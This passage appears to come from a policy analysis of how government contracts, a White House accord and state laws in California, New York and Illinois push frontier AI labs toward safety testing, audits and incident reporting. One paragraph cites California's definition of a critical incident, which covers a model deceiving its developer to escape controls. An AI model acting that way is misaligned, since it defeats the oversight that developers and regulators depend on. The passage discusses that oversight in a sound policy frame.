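Civilian government is already starting to demand fewer refusals too. Tillipman quotes a draft General Services Administration clause that would bar an AI system from refusing to produce data or analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". If every federal agency wanted the same unrestricted version of a model, the lab that makes it would have more reason to build that version well, and contractors working for those agencies might ask for it too.

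Government restrictions can affect commercial customers quickly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Business Standard, and restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. DoD's designation also affected businesses quickly. Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about it, and trade associations told the court that their members might have to re-engineer products containing Claude. A test requirement for one government version has no such immediate effect on other customers, so its influence on commercial models would be slower and harder to see.

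### Audits that don't depend on DoD

Frontier labs would face pressure to test their models even if DoD asked for nothing. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on December 3 that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards.

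The six companies in the accord include Anthropic, which DoD still excludes as a supply-chain risk. They don't include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle or Reflection, which are four of the eight companies in DoD's classified agreements. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may suffer politically, but it doesn't automatically lose a payment or a contract.

State laws are binding. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the laws in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

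| Source of pressure | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | December 31, 2026; minimum standards due January 31, 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
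| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and OpenAI takes in that much revenue every ten or eleven minutes. But state law has a big advantage over a contract, because the officials who enforce it don't use the model for military work and DoD can't waive it when its analysts are short of time.

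California also addresses the reporting disincentive through its definition of a critical incident, which includes a model that deceives its developer to escape controls but excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. A lab can therefore test for this behavior without creating a reportable incident. However, the state doesn't learn about warning signs that appear only in tests. DoD needs those warnings before it relies on a model, so it would do better to require the reports and protect the labs that make them.

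Defense contracts would duplicate much of the state laws' general paperwork. If the pending Senate bills passed, a lab might have to report the same serious incident to New York within 72 hours, to DoD within 72 hours or seven days, and to California within 15 days. DoD could accept the state filing and ask only for missing information, such as which military systems run the affected model.

Contracts add the most where state officials and company auditors can't easily reach. An auditor without a security clearance can't examine how a model behaves on a classified targeting task, and an audit of the lab's commercial model may reveal little about a government version with different safeguards. New York's law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, so it wouldn't cover the 12-person company that adds instructions and tools to a lab's model. DoD could require tests of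 that company's finished product. From 2028, it could also ask labs for their Illinois audit reports and use its own cleared testers for the government versions and classified tasks that those audits leave out.
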